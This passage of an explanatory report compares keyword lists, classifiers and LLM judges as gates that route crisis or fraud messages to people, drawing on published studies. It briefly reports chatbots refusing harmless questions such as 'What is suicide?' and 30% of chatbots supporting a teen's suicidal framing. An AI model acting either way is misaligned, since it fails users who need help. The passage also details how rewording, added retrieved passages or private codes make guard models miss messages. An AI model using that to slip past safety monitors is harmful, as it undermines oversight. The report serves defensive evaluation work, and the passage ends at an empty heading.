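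The list and the model each caught 86% of the 749 sensitive entries, so each missed about 105. The list's precision was 57% and the model's was 36%, which means about 490 false alarms for the list and 1,150 for the model. A reviewer using the model would have had to read about 660 more entries to find the same number of sensitive ones.

The list did this well because the team had adapted it to the way teenagers write, starting from lists that other researchers had built for a crisis text line and an online therapy service. Two of those older lists did worse than GPT-4o mini on the same entries. An operator who uses an existing list without adapting it will therefore probably do worse than the LLM, even though the tailored list did better.

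The tailored list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40 in a younger and less acutely ill group, where only 34 of 54,221 entries referred to suicide. Bloom and colleagues did not test the LLM on this group. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model might raise far fewer false alarms. These messages were also not written to an AI agent, and teenagers joking with friends use words about suicide in ways that customers of a support service rarely do.

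Luo ran three kinds of gate on the same text, which is rare, though the text was the chatbot's replies and not the users' messages. Besides the keyword lists, the study includes an entailment model, which estimates whether a reply implies a label such as "manipulative". Nobody trained it on examples of these harms, so it is at best a stand-in for a trained classifier. The study also tests three LLM judges, of which the table shows GPT-4o mini. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

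| Harm in the reply | Keyword list | Entailment model | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 50%, 86% | 93%, 64% | 82%, 81% |
| Manipulation | 14%, 100% | 98%, 53% | 100%, 68% |
| Discrimination | 25%, 90% | 84%, 76% | 99%, 71% |
| Insults | 19%, 91% | 79%, 81% | 91%, 75% |
| Psychological harm | 33%, 92% | 92%, 63% | 100%, 65% |

The judge had high recall, but it also flagged many harmless replies. For psychological harm, GPT-4o mini caught every harmful reply but also flagged about 54% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of texts were harmful, that false alarm rate would push precision below 2%. Luo also tried a debate, in which one LLM argues that a reply is harmful, another argues that it is safe, and a third decides. Recall was at least 95% for every kind of harm, but precision fell as low as 52%. Flagging every reply would have given 100% recall and 50% precision,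 because half of the test replies were harmful.

*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* compared LLMs with classifiers on patients' written accounts of themselves and found that they performed about equally. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from an at-risk patient scores higher than a randomly chosen text from another patient. Random guessing would give 0.5. For suicide risk, the best LLM given no examples reached 0.731, and the best classifier built on an embedding model reached 0.739. The classifier's 95% interval runs from 0.665 to 0.807, so the difference is too small to show that either is better.

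AUC has the advantage of not depending on a threshold. Recall does depend on one, and this explains some apparently large differences between gates.

### The same ranking with a different threshold

Before LLM judges became common, researchers studying crisis lines mostly compared newer classifiers with older ones. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the western United States. Counsellors had rated about 15% of the conversations as more than low risk. A neural network caught 62% of these, and logistic regression on word frequencies caught 39.5%.

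The neural network and the older word-frequency model were almost equally good at ranking riskier conversations above safer ones, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88. But by the paper's error rates, the neural network would flag about 150 of every 1,000 conversations, against about 77 for the word-frequency model. Lowering the word-frequency model's threshold until it also flagged 150 would close at least part of the gap in recall. The paper doesn't report recall at equal numbers of flags, so how much of the gap would remain is unknown.

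The Cerebral team chose its threshold more deliberately. It asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and after discussion settled on 20. This gave a threshold score of 0.01, which is low enough to explain much of the system's high recall.

Better language models did help in a study of krisenchat, a German crisis chat for young people. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) sorted sessions from 2021 and 2022 into three classes: not suicidal, suicidal thoughts, and advanced engagement, which covers specific methods, plans and attempts. One classifier used a transformer, which interprets each word in context, and the other used a fixed vector for each word.

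For advanced engagement, the transformer's recall was 72% and the word-vector model's was 28%. For suicidal thoughts, the word-vector model did slightly better, with 69% against 65%. Many of these errors confuse the two suicidal classes. A counsellor needs that distinction, but a gate that escalates both classes would still catch these sessions. According to the paper, the transformer misclassified 1% of suicidal sessions as harmless, compared with 17% for the word-vector model.

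The 1% figure overstates how well the transformer performs. The team left out sessions that were too short to assess, and replaced control sessions that turned out to contain suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. It also enlarged the test set from 337 sessions to 420 by copying examples of the rarer classes, so some sessions counted more than once.

In both crisis-line studies, the classifiers also read whole sessions after the fact, whereas a gate usually has much less text because it has to decide on a person's first message. The SafeUT text also included the counsellor's messages. A counsellor who suspects a risk will ask about suicide, so the model could learn partly from the counsellor's suspicion.

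### What the test messages are like

The Verily study shows how much recall can depend on the test messages. Nelson and colleagues ran three filters on two datasets labeled by clinicians. One was the set of 1,800 simulated messages, and the other was 794 messages about mental health from a public NVIDIA dataset. Half the messages in each dataset were crises.

Verily's filter is an LLM judge: a GPT model with a detailed clinical prompt. It was compared with two trained classifiers, OpenAI's general moderation model, which has 13 fixed categories, and an NVIDIA guard model, which has 23. The precision figures in the table are Nelson and colleagues' projections for traffic in which 2% of messages are crises.

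| | Verily's filter | OpenAI's moderation model | NVIDIA's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated messages: recall | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Simulated messages: specificity | 99.2% | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| Simulated messages: projected precision | 72% | 90% | 6% |
| NVIDIA messages: recall | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| NVIDIA messages: specificity | 85.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| NVIDIA messages: projected precision | 12% | 15% | 14% |

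Verily's filter has by far the highest recall on the simulated messages. On the NVIDIA messages, it still misses the fewest crises, 7 of 397, compared with 37 for NVIDIA's guard and 47 for OpenAI's model. But its recall lead over OpenAI's model shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, and its projected precision falls from 72% to 12%.

The harmless messages probably explain much of the fall in precision. In the simulated set they are about appointments, insurance, laboratory results and diet, and few could be mistaken for a crisis. The filter raised 7 false alarms on 900 of them. It raised 56 on the 397 harmless messages in the NVIDIA set, which the team had selected for the topic of suicide and self-harm. A service whose users often talk about low moods without being in danger should expect a false alarm rate closer to the one on the NVIDIA set.

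The types of crisis differ too. Verily's set has nine equal groups. OpenAI didn't build its model to detect two of them, neglect and psychosis, and the model's categories only partly cover abuse, eating disorders and substance misuse. The model caught 10% of the messages about neglect and 21% of those about psychosis. Much of its poor total therefore reflects the limits of what it was built to detect. Suicide and self-harm do fall within its categories, but it caught only 68% and 70% of those messages, even though 91% of the crisis messages in the set state the risk outright. Nelson and colleagues used the model's yes-or-no flag, so the study doesn't show what a lower threshold would have achieved.

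Eight of the nine authors, including the two clinicians who labelled the simulated set, work for Verily and hold shares in it. All the messages were in English, had no surrounding conversation, and did not come from real users. The NVIDIA set is instead biased toward NVIDIA's own guard, because NVIDIA used some of the set to train it.

The study is good evidence that a general moderation filter is a poor way to catch crisis messages. It is weaker evidence that LLM judges beat trained classifiers, because the judge was the only one of the three systems designed for the task. A classifier trained on Verily's nine groups might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

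### Looking for misses in real conversations

Real conversations contain the indirect and half-finished remarks that simulated messages tend to lack, but someone has to search them for the sensitive messages that were missed. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

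Ash has two layers of protection. The first is a safety classifier that monitors what the user writes. An embedding model flags possible signs of suicide or self-harm, and a slower LLM confirms or rejects them. If the LLM confirms a sign, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human support. The second layer is the chatbot itself, which can detect a risk and give the user a crisis line.

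To look for misses, the team had a separate LLM judge read every conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the safety classifier did not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to read | 276 | 68 |
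| Confirmed as a real risk | 45 | 35 |

Clinicians confirmed a real risk in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. If all 300 of the classifier's September catches were real, it caught 300 of the 345 real risks among the judge-flagged conversations, or 87%. The same calculation for December gives 156 of 191, or 82%. These figures are upper limits on its recall, because clinicians didn't check the classifier's own catches and every false alarm among them would lower the figures.

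The team changed the judge's threshold between September and December, so the drop from 87% to 82% doesn't show that the classifier got worse. In September, one vote out of four was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians, and 231 of the 276 they read contained no risk. The clinicians couldn't keep up with that many, so in December the team required three votes.

The judge can also miss conversations, and those never reach a clinician. To check for this, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six with a real risk, and the judge had flagged all six. That is a recall of 100%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. A judge that missed nearly half of all such conversations would still flag all six about one time in forty.

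The random sample also suggests that the classifier's recall is well below its ceiling. Six in 600 is 1%, or about 200 conversations in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those, it caught at most 120, or 60%. This estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. The interval for the base rate extends to about 2.2%, or 430 conversations, in which case the classifier could have caught up to 81%.

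The chatbot made up for most of these misses. It gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, and the three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user had written only an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. The classifier also missed a user's references to self-harm in a private code of symbols and colours, which the chatbot understood from earlier in the conversation.

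This is why the paper can report three failures in 20,000 conversations although its classifier missed at least 80. It counts a failure only when the user received no crisis resources, and the chatbot itself gave them in the other 77. An organisation that requires a handover to a person couldn't count those 77 replies as successes, so the relevant figure for its planning is at least 80 misses.

The audit found no failures among the 600 random conversations. By the rule of three, failures could still occur in up to 0.5% of all conversations, which is half as many as the roughly 1% that involved a risk.

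### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring recall requires knowing which messages are sensitive. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts with backgrounds in psychology, mental-health practice and lived experience sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none. They agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55 between pairs. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.65.

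Most of the disagreement was about where a crisis begins. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. For risky behaviour, this happened 36% of the time. A gate that copied one expert's labels exactly would therefore miss about half of another's anxiety crises. The experts rarely confused the remaining categories, such as suicidal thoughts, so a recall figure for suicide is more trustworthy than one for "mental-health crises" in general.

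The two clinicians who labelled Verily's simulated messages agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. This suggests that they worked carefully, but also that few of the messages were hard to label. A filter that does well on these messages still hasn't been tested on ones that experts disagree about.

Wrong labels can also make a gate look worse than it is. At SafeUT, reviewers reread 32 conversations that counsellors had rated as higher risk and the neural network had not. They agreed with the network's rating on 15. The test set contained about 88 higher-risk conversations, so the network had caught roughly 56, or 64%. If those 15 weren't misses, it caught 56 of 73, or 77%. This correction is only partial, because the reviewers didn't reread the 56 conversations that both the network and the counsellors had rated as higher risk.

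Even with reliable labels, somebody has to decide which messages the gate should catch. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that their keyword list flagged in one group of teenagers. About 53% referred to suicide. Of those, roughly 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own sincere, current and active suicidal thoughts or acts. Under that strict definition, the list's precision is about 8%. Many of the other entries could still need a person's attention, such as one from a teenager worried about a friend. A bank has the same problem on a smaller scale when it decides whether "I think I left my card at the restaurant" counts as reporting a lost card.

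### Why the figures cannot be ranked

None of these studies runs a keyword list, a trained classifier and an LLM judge on the same real user messages. Bloom and colleagues test two of the three kinds on real text. Luo comes closest to testing all three, but uses an untrained classifier and tests replies instead of user messages. At Cerebral, the classifier ran only on messages that the keyword list had passed on, so the two were never compared on the same full set of messages.

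Recall figures from separate studies can't be reliably compared, because a single system's recall can vary widely between datasets. OpenAI's moderation model caught 42% of the crises in one of Verily's two tests and 88% in the other. That variation could account for the differences between the reported figures, which are 99% for Cerebral's keyword list, 99% for Verily's LLM judge, 86% for GPT-4o mini on teenagers' phones, and at most 87% for Ash's classifier.

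Specificity varies just as much. When the Cerebral team first tested its classifier, on messages mostly from the week before a known crisis, specificity was 12%. In live use, it was 97% on the messages that reached the classifier. According to the team, this is because harmless messages from people about to have a crisis are harder to tell from sensitive ones. Most harmless messages in live traffic are more like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone."

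The studies also measure recall differently. Cerebral's recall is per message, and Ash's is per conversation. Verily knew the right answer for every message in its test, whereas Cerebral knew only about the misses that staff reported. A more thorough search for misses will find more of them and lower the reported recall for the same gate.

To find out which gate misses the fewest sensitive messages, a bank would have to test the candidates on the same labelled sample of its own messages, with thresholds set so that each gate escalates the same number. If the numbers differ, the gate that flags the most messages will usually appear to miss the fewest sensitive ones.

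## What happens when the same thing is said in other words?

A bank customer whose card was stolen may write "somebody nicked my card", "my card has gone from my bag" or "there are payments here I never made". All three should go to a person, but the bank's keyword rules catch none of them. A trained classifier or an LLM judge may well catch all three, but it will give each a different score, and one may fall below the threshold.

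### Why word lists miss rewordings

People choose different words for the same thing far more often than those who write word lists expect. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%.

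Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, notes that people who want to remove a file might try the command "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit", "destroy", "lose", "change" or "trash". Accepting synonyms helps a great deal, but even 20 synonyms for a command gave only about an 80% chance of a match. Whole sentences vary more, and one group of linguists listed 7,000 ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers, all using common words and ordinary grammar.

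These figures are too pessimistic for a gate in one respect, because the people in the 1987 study had to produce a single matching term, whereas a keyword gate needs to recognise only one of the many words in a message. But the same pattern applies to a gate. The first few words on a list account for most of its matches, and the remaining misses are spread over many rare expressions that nobody thought to add.

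### The lawyers who trusted their searches

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. A company was using it to search just under 40,000 documents for its defense in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) identifies the case as a $237 million dispute over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system.

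Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into a keyword search and revised it until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the collection where missed documents seemed most likely. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their searches had missed them.

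Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, recall (the share of relevant documents found) averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because the samples covered only some of the documents that the searches did not retrieve.

The missed documents show how much wording can depend on the writer. The lawyers had searched for "accident" together with some relevant names. People who were critical of what happened called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". Other documents described broken machines as "sick" or "dead", or misspelt "gauge" as "guage". For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that turned up further relevant documents.

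The paralegals couldn't search for every broad term on its own, because many single words would have returned over 10,000 documents. They required several words at once instead, and each added word lowered recall. In Blair and Maron's example, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a certain word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, so the word finds 42% of relevant documents. If the search also requires a second word, for which those chances are 50% and 60%, it finds 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6%. This assumes that the words occur independently, which probably overstates the loss. The bank's rule has the same weakness. It requires "stole" near "card", so it misses "someone stole my Visa".

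The lawyers were confident because they saw only what the searches found, and 79% of that was relevant. A manager who judges a gate by reading the messages it escalates is in the same position, because those messages may look well chosen even when most of the sensitive ones go to the agent.

The 20% figure is a poor forecast for a keyword gate. The lawyers needed new searches for dozens of topics, whereas a gate's list covers a few topics and its owner can improve it for years. The list adapted to teenagers' phones caught 86% of the messages it was meant to catch, and the one adapted to Cerebral's patients caught at least 95%. Salton (1986), a pioneer of text search, replied that STAIRS's results were typical of the systems then in use. According to Blair, IBM's own studies had put STAIRS's recall at 80% to 90%, so the vendor's figure was no more reliable than the lawyers' impression.

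### When a learned gate changes its verdict

A label flip is a change in a learned gate's verdict when a message is reworded but keeps its meaning. It happens when the rewording moves the gate's score across the threshold.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often six open guard models from 2024 changed their label when a chatbot's reply was reworded. The guards scored replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe.

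For the main test, a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from a dataset on hate speech. It then rephrased each reply several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and discarded any rephrasing that it judged to differ in meaning from the original. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the original replies by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 or more) and ambiguous (in between). The table gives the share of replies in each group for which at least one rephrasing changed the verdict.

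| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

If "unsafe" stands for "needs a person", the first column is the worrying one, because it suggests that a message the gate would escalate with high confidence often has a rewording that the gate would pass straight to the agent.

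These figures make the problem look larger than it is, however, because a single flip is enough to count the whole set. If each reply had ten rephrasings that flipped independently, rates of 36% to 75% would mean that only 4% to 13% of individual rephrasings flipped. Some of the confidently unsafe groups were probably also small, since the unrounded figures for two of the guards, 35.71% and 53.12%, match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32.

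A flip isn't always an error either, because the flip rate compares a guard's verdicts with each other and not with a correct answer. Where most replies are harmless, some of the low scores will be mistakes caused by a word such as "unsafe" in the refusal above, and a rephrasing that drops the word corrects them.

Rephrasing sometimes changes the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs Qwen labelled equivalent met the study's standard for similar meaning. Keeping only its most confident judgments raised this to 92% but left 24 of the 1,379 pairs. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in", which scored 0.21, with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which scored 0.90. The second allows authorised people in, so a higher score may be reasonable.

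Other examples are hard to excuse. A reply saying that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from the rest of society scored 0.26, while a version in official language, which recommended separating them "for their own protection", scored 0.87. Subtracting each score from 1 gives risks of 0.74 and 0.13, so a lower escalation threshold, such as 0.05, would have caught both versions.

### Training a guard to be consistent

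Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a reply the same score, without any human labels. For *n* versions with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they chose a target *t* and adjusted the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

*L* = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

The choice of target matters a great deal. Using the mean as the target produced few flips, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Some guards no longer scored any reply as confidently unsafe. Few flips don't show that a guard is useful, because a guard that labels everything safe never flips.

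The method that worked best converts the scores to log-odds and sets the target based on the shape of their distribution. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, the target is around the 75th percentile. Otherwise it is about the 40th. The second rule is somewhat suspect in an escalation gate, because it trains the guard to ignore the few wordings that raised an alarm. Where a miss is a thousand times as bad as a review, an operator might prefer to keep the target low there too.

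With this method, the flip rate averaged over the three groups fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma improved most in consistency, with an average flip rate of 6.5% after training, but it still classified only 49% of the human-labelled replies correctly.

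The guards also judged replies rewritten in styles they hadn't been trained on: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. Flips among replies confidently rated unsafe fell for all six guards, in one case from 85% to 27%. Among replies confidently rated safe, flips became more common for three of the six, which would mean more false alarms if those guards decided which messages go to a human.

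Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident scores, can reduce flip rates. For ShieldGemma, the rate in the ambiguous group dropped from 50% to 3%. This happens only because the correction moves replies from one confidence group to another. It never moves a score across 0.5, so the verdicts and the total number of flips stay the same. An operator who wants fewer flips at that threshold has to change the model.

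The study's biggest limitation for the bank is that it reworded chatbot replies, which are usually tidy and complete, whereas messages from worried customers often aren't. To test its own gate, the bank could ask staff to reword 100 real sensitive messages in ten ways each, then count the share of rewordings the gate misses and the share of messages with at least one miss. The first figure estimates how many customers would fail to reach a person, and the second shows how many kinds of case the gate can miss.

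### When harmless text surrounds the message

The same user message can also get a different verdict when the text around it changes. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds passages from a document search to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how guards behave when they also read those passages.

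Researchers gave five guard models 6,795 harmful queries from public test sets, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The models were three generations of Llama Guard, up to Llama Guard 4, and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models with a safety prompt. On average, adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts, with a range of 3% to 24%.

Every query was harmful, so any flip from "harmful" to "safe" was an error. On average, 72% of flips went in that direction. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of the queries, and about 90% of those flips were misses, so about 22 of every 100 queries went from caught to missed and about 2 went the other way.

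A single passage caused much of the damage, and further passages added little. Randomly chosen passages did less harm than relevant ones for three of the guards and more for the other two. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt that took account of the added context helped much.

A gate should therefore run on the customer's message before the system adds any search results, as Gate 1 does in Jason Liu's design for patients' questions. Support messages often contain other harmless text, such as email signatures, legal notices and quoted threads. The study didn't test these, but its results are a good reason to strip them out, or at least to test the gate with and without them.

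### Codes and hints

Some people refer to a risk without naming it. The Ash user did this with a private code that the chatbot interpreted correctly and the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues report that shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar. Colours showed how serious the risk was, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it" and red meaning "about to do it". Once the user wrote only in code, the messages contained nothing explicit for the classifier to detect.

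More training on paraphrases wouldn't have solved this, because "red" only meant that someone was about to hurt themselves in that particular conversation. Adding the word to a keyword list would flag every customer who mentions a red card or a red dress.

People in conversation settle on shared names for things all the time, and private codes are an extreme form of this. In experiments that Brennan describes, pairs of people who couldn't see each other had to match sets of picture cards. When a set contained several fish, they agreed on a detailed name for one of them, such as "the rainbow fish". When a later set had only one fish, "fish" would have been enough, but about half the time they kept the detailed name. People in different conversations chose the same name for the same object only about 10% of the time.

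Conversations with an agent probably work in a similar way. A bank customer might describe a caller who claimed to be from the fraud team and asked for a transfer, then write "he wants another one" an hour later. Anyone who has read the first message knows this is urgent, but a gate that checks only the latest message has almost no evidence of that.

The habit of adopting shared terms can also help a keyword gate. In one of the experiments, people typed questions to a simulated database system that sometimes used a different word from theirs, such as "school" for "college". They switched to the system's word 37% of the time when it used the word in its answer, and 94% of the time when it asked whether that was what they meant. An agent that asks "Do you want to report a stolen card?" will therefore often get a reply that the gate can match. This doesn't help with the first message, which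 the customer writes before seeing the agent's words.

Indirect speech is a particular concern with adolescents. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US service Crisis Text Line, describes young people's disclosures as often indirect, ambiguous and spread over several messages. Chatbots respond well to plain statements but much less well to disclosures like these. In one study in the review, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

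In another study, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. Each sentence is ordinary on its own, but together they should worry a reader. Chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect prompts like this at least 20% of the time. A gate that scores each sentence separately, like the one for school pupils described earlier, would probably pass both.

Zuromski and colleagues conclude that detection may need to follow the whole conversation, so that an ambiguous remark counts for more after earlier signs of distress. They also recommend frequent updates, because young people's language about suicide changes quickly. The evidence is indirect, because the studies tested chatbots' replies rather than gates, and none of the youth studies examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Examples like the Ash user's code, where the later messages can't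 be understood on their own, are stronger support for reading the whole conversation.

A gate that reads the whole conversation can miss a harmful request, because a long chat contains plenty of harmless text, which can hide the request, as the Wikipedia test showed. The gate may also escalate every message that follows a theft, even after a person has dealt with it, because the theft stays in the history. One sensible design scores the latest message twice, once alone and once with the earlier conversation, and escalates if either score is high enough. This design still needs a record of which risks a person has already handled.

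### Alarming words in harmless messages

The opposite error occurs when a harmless message contains a word that usually signals trouble. The bank's rule looks for "lost" within five words of "card", so it escalates "I'm lost, where are the card settings?" Adding synonyms to catch more thefts makes such errors more likely, because each synonym has other meanings. Brennan cites a finding by Furnas and colleagues that in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command 15% of the time.

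Learned gates avoid many of these mistakes, but they still react to alarming words, as the guard did to "unsafe" in a refusal. Zuromski and colleagues cite work in which many chatbots had the same problem and refused harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" A customer planning a holiday might ask a bank, "What happens if my card is stolen abroad?" The bank's gate could mistake this for a theft report, because the words are almost the same and only the "if" shows that nothing has happened yet.

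The bank can afford many of these false alarms because checking one costs far less than a miss. In mental health, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and can also harm the user. The review mentions interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, some of whom found being referred to a crisis line distressing. A service should account for that harm when setting its threshold, which raises the threshold somewhat.

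It can also reduce the harm by making the first response less drastic. Ash's crisis banner, for example, lets the chatbot continue the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues note that the banner may therefore appear when someone describes suicidal thoughts from years ago, while the chatbot keeps discussing them. A gate that hands every such message to a person must interrupt the conversation to give the same protection.

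## What happens when the message is in another language?

If a customer writes to the bank in Polish, English-only patterns like those in the freeCodeCamp agent will almost never match the message. The bank can translate its keywords, but the matching rules around them are also written for English.

### What breaks in a word list

An English keyword list needs only "card" and "cards". Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, and *karta* (card) has ten distinct forms. Eight of them could easily appear in a message that needs a human's attention.

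| Form | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| karta | Zginęła mi karta | My card has gone missing |
| karty | Nie mam karty w portfelu | My card isn't in my wallet |
| kartę | Ukradli mi kartę | They stole my card |
| kartą | Ktoś płaci moją kartą | Someone is paying with my card |
| karcie | Na karcie są płatności, których nie robiłam | There are payments on my card that I didn't make |
| kart | Skradziono mi kilka kart | Someone stole several of my cards |
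| kartami | Ktoś płaci moimi kartami | Someone is paying with my cards |
| kartach | Na obu kartach są nieznane płatności | There are unknown payments on both cards |

The other two forms, *kartom* and *karto*, are rare in this context. Many people also type without Polish accents, which adds *karte*.

A pattern that accepts any word starting with "kart" covers nine of the ten forms but misses *karcie*, where the *t* changes to *c*. It also matches *karton* (a cardboard box). Verbs are harder. A man who has lost something writes *zgubiłem*, and a woman writes *zgubiłam*. Most words for stealing contain "krad", but the infinitive *ukraść* does not. A rule that looks for "krad" would also match *wkradł się błąd*, a common way to say that an error has crept into a document. A program that reduces each word to its dictionary form solves much of this, but the bank needs a good one for every language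 it supports.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. In Chinese, "my card was stolen" is 我的卡被偷了, where 偷 means "steal". A regular expression with word boundaries treats the whole sentence as one word, so it never finds 偷. Without the boundaries, it finds 偷 but also matches 偷偷 ("secretly"), so the gate escalates a message from a customer who wants to buy a present without their partner noticing. The bank's rule that "stolen" must be within five words of "card" can't be applied until another program has split the sentence into words.

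Some languages are written in more than one script. Serbian speakers write "card" as *картица* or *kartica*, and a simple conversion table handles both. Hindi is harder because many people type it in Latin letters without a standard spelling, so *chori* (theft) may also appear as *chory* or *choree*. They often mix in English too, as in "Mera card chori ho gaya, please block kar do" ("My card has been stolen, please block it"). The English list matches "card" but not "chori", and a Hindi list in Devanagari script matches nothing. The negation check looks at the words before the keyword, so it misses the "nahi" (not) that follows "chori" in "Mera card chori nahi hua" ("My card wasn't stolen").

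Running every language's keyword list on every message would handle mixed languages, but the same word can mean different things in different languages. *Gift* is German for poison, so a German crisis list containing it would escalate every English question about gift cards.

A keyword list can also fail without anyone noticing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of guard models trained on data in 46 languages, most of it machine-translated. Translation models sometimes refused to translate harmful text, and a filter searched for English phrases to remove those refusals. One model refused in Swahili, so its refusal passed the filter and entered the data labelled as a harmless message. The developers replaced the phrases with an embedding model that compares each text with 16 known refusals. Real refusals in various languages had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95, and ordinary content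 scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated them.

### How a classifier transfers between languages

That filter worked because a multilingual embedding model gives a text and its translation similar vectors. A trained classifier can use the same property. If a Marathi theft report gets a vector close to that of its Hindi translation, a classifier trained on the vectors of Hindi examples will usually give both the same label.

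In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this to build a guard for 100 languages with training data in only 13. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the vectors for each language, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how close those averages were. They then picked one or two widely used languages from each cluster, translated a labelled English safety dataset into them, and fine-tuned the encoder.

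The larger version, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 on six English test sets. On translations of the same tests into 11 languages it wasn't trained on, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese), with a mean of 84.8. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi version scored 86.1, slightly better than the 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi.

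A classifier does somewhat better when its training language is close to the language of the message. On six Indian languages, training on Hindi scored 86.3 and training on Chinese 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by less than a point. Training on both languages gave the best results for both groups. Icelandic did worst of the 11 languages even though it uses the Latin alphabet. Bansal and Mishra attribute this to its many word forms, which the encoder splits into small fragments. So inflection, which makes word lists fail, also makes a classifier somewhat less accurate.

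These averages probably make transfer across languages look better than it is. Several of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. One set, JBB-Behaviors, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and flagging everything would give an F1 of 67. The larger model scored 78 on it in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai. An escalation gate with this performance could send many harmless Thai messages to human reviewers.

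The non-English tests are machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, an untranslated dataset about local cultural norms, the larger model's F1 was 57 and the smaller one's was 69. The larger model did well on mixed-language text, scoring 92 on a set of attack prompts that switch between languages. Llama Guard 3 scored 77 on the same set, and a small guard called DuoGuard scored 53.

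### Guards tested on local rules

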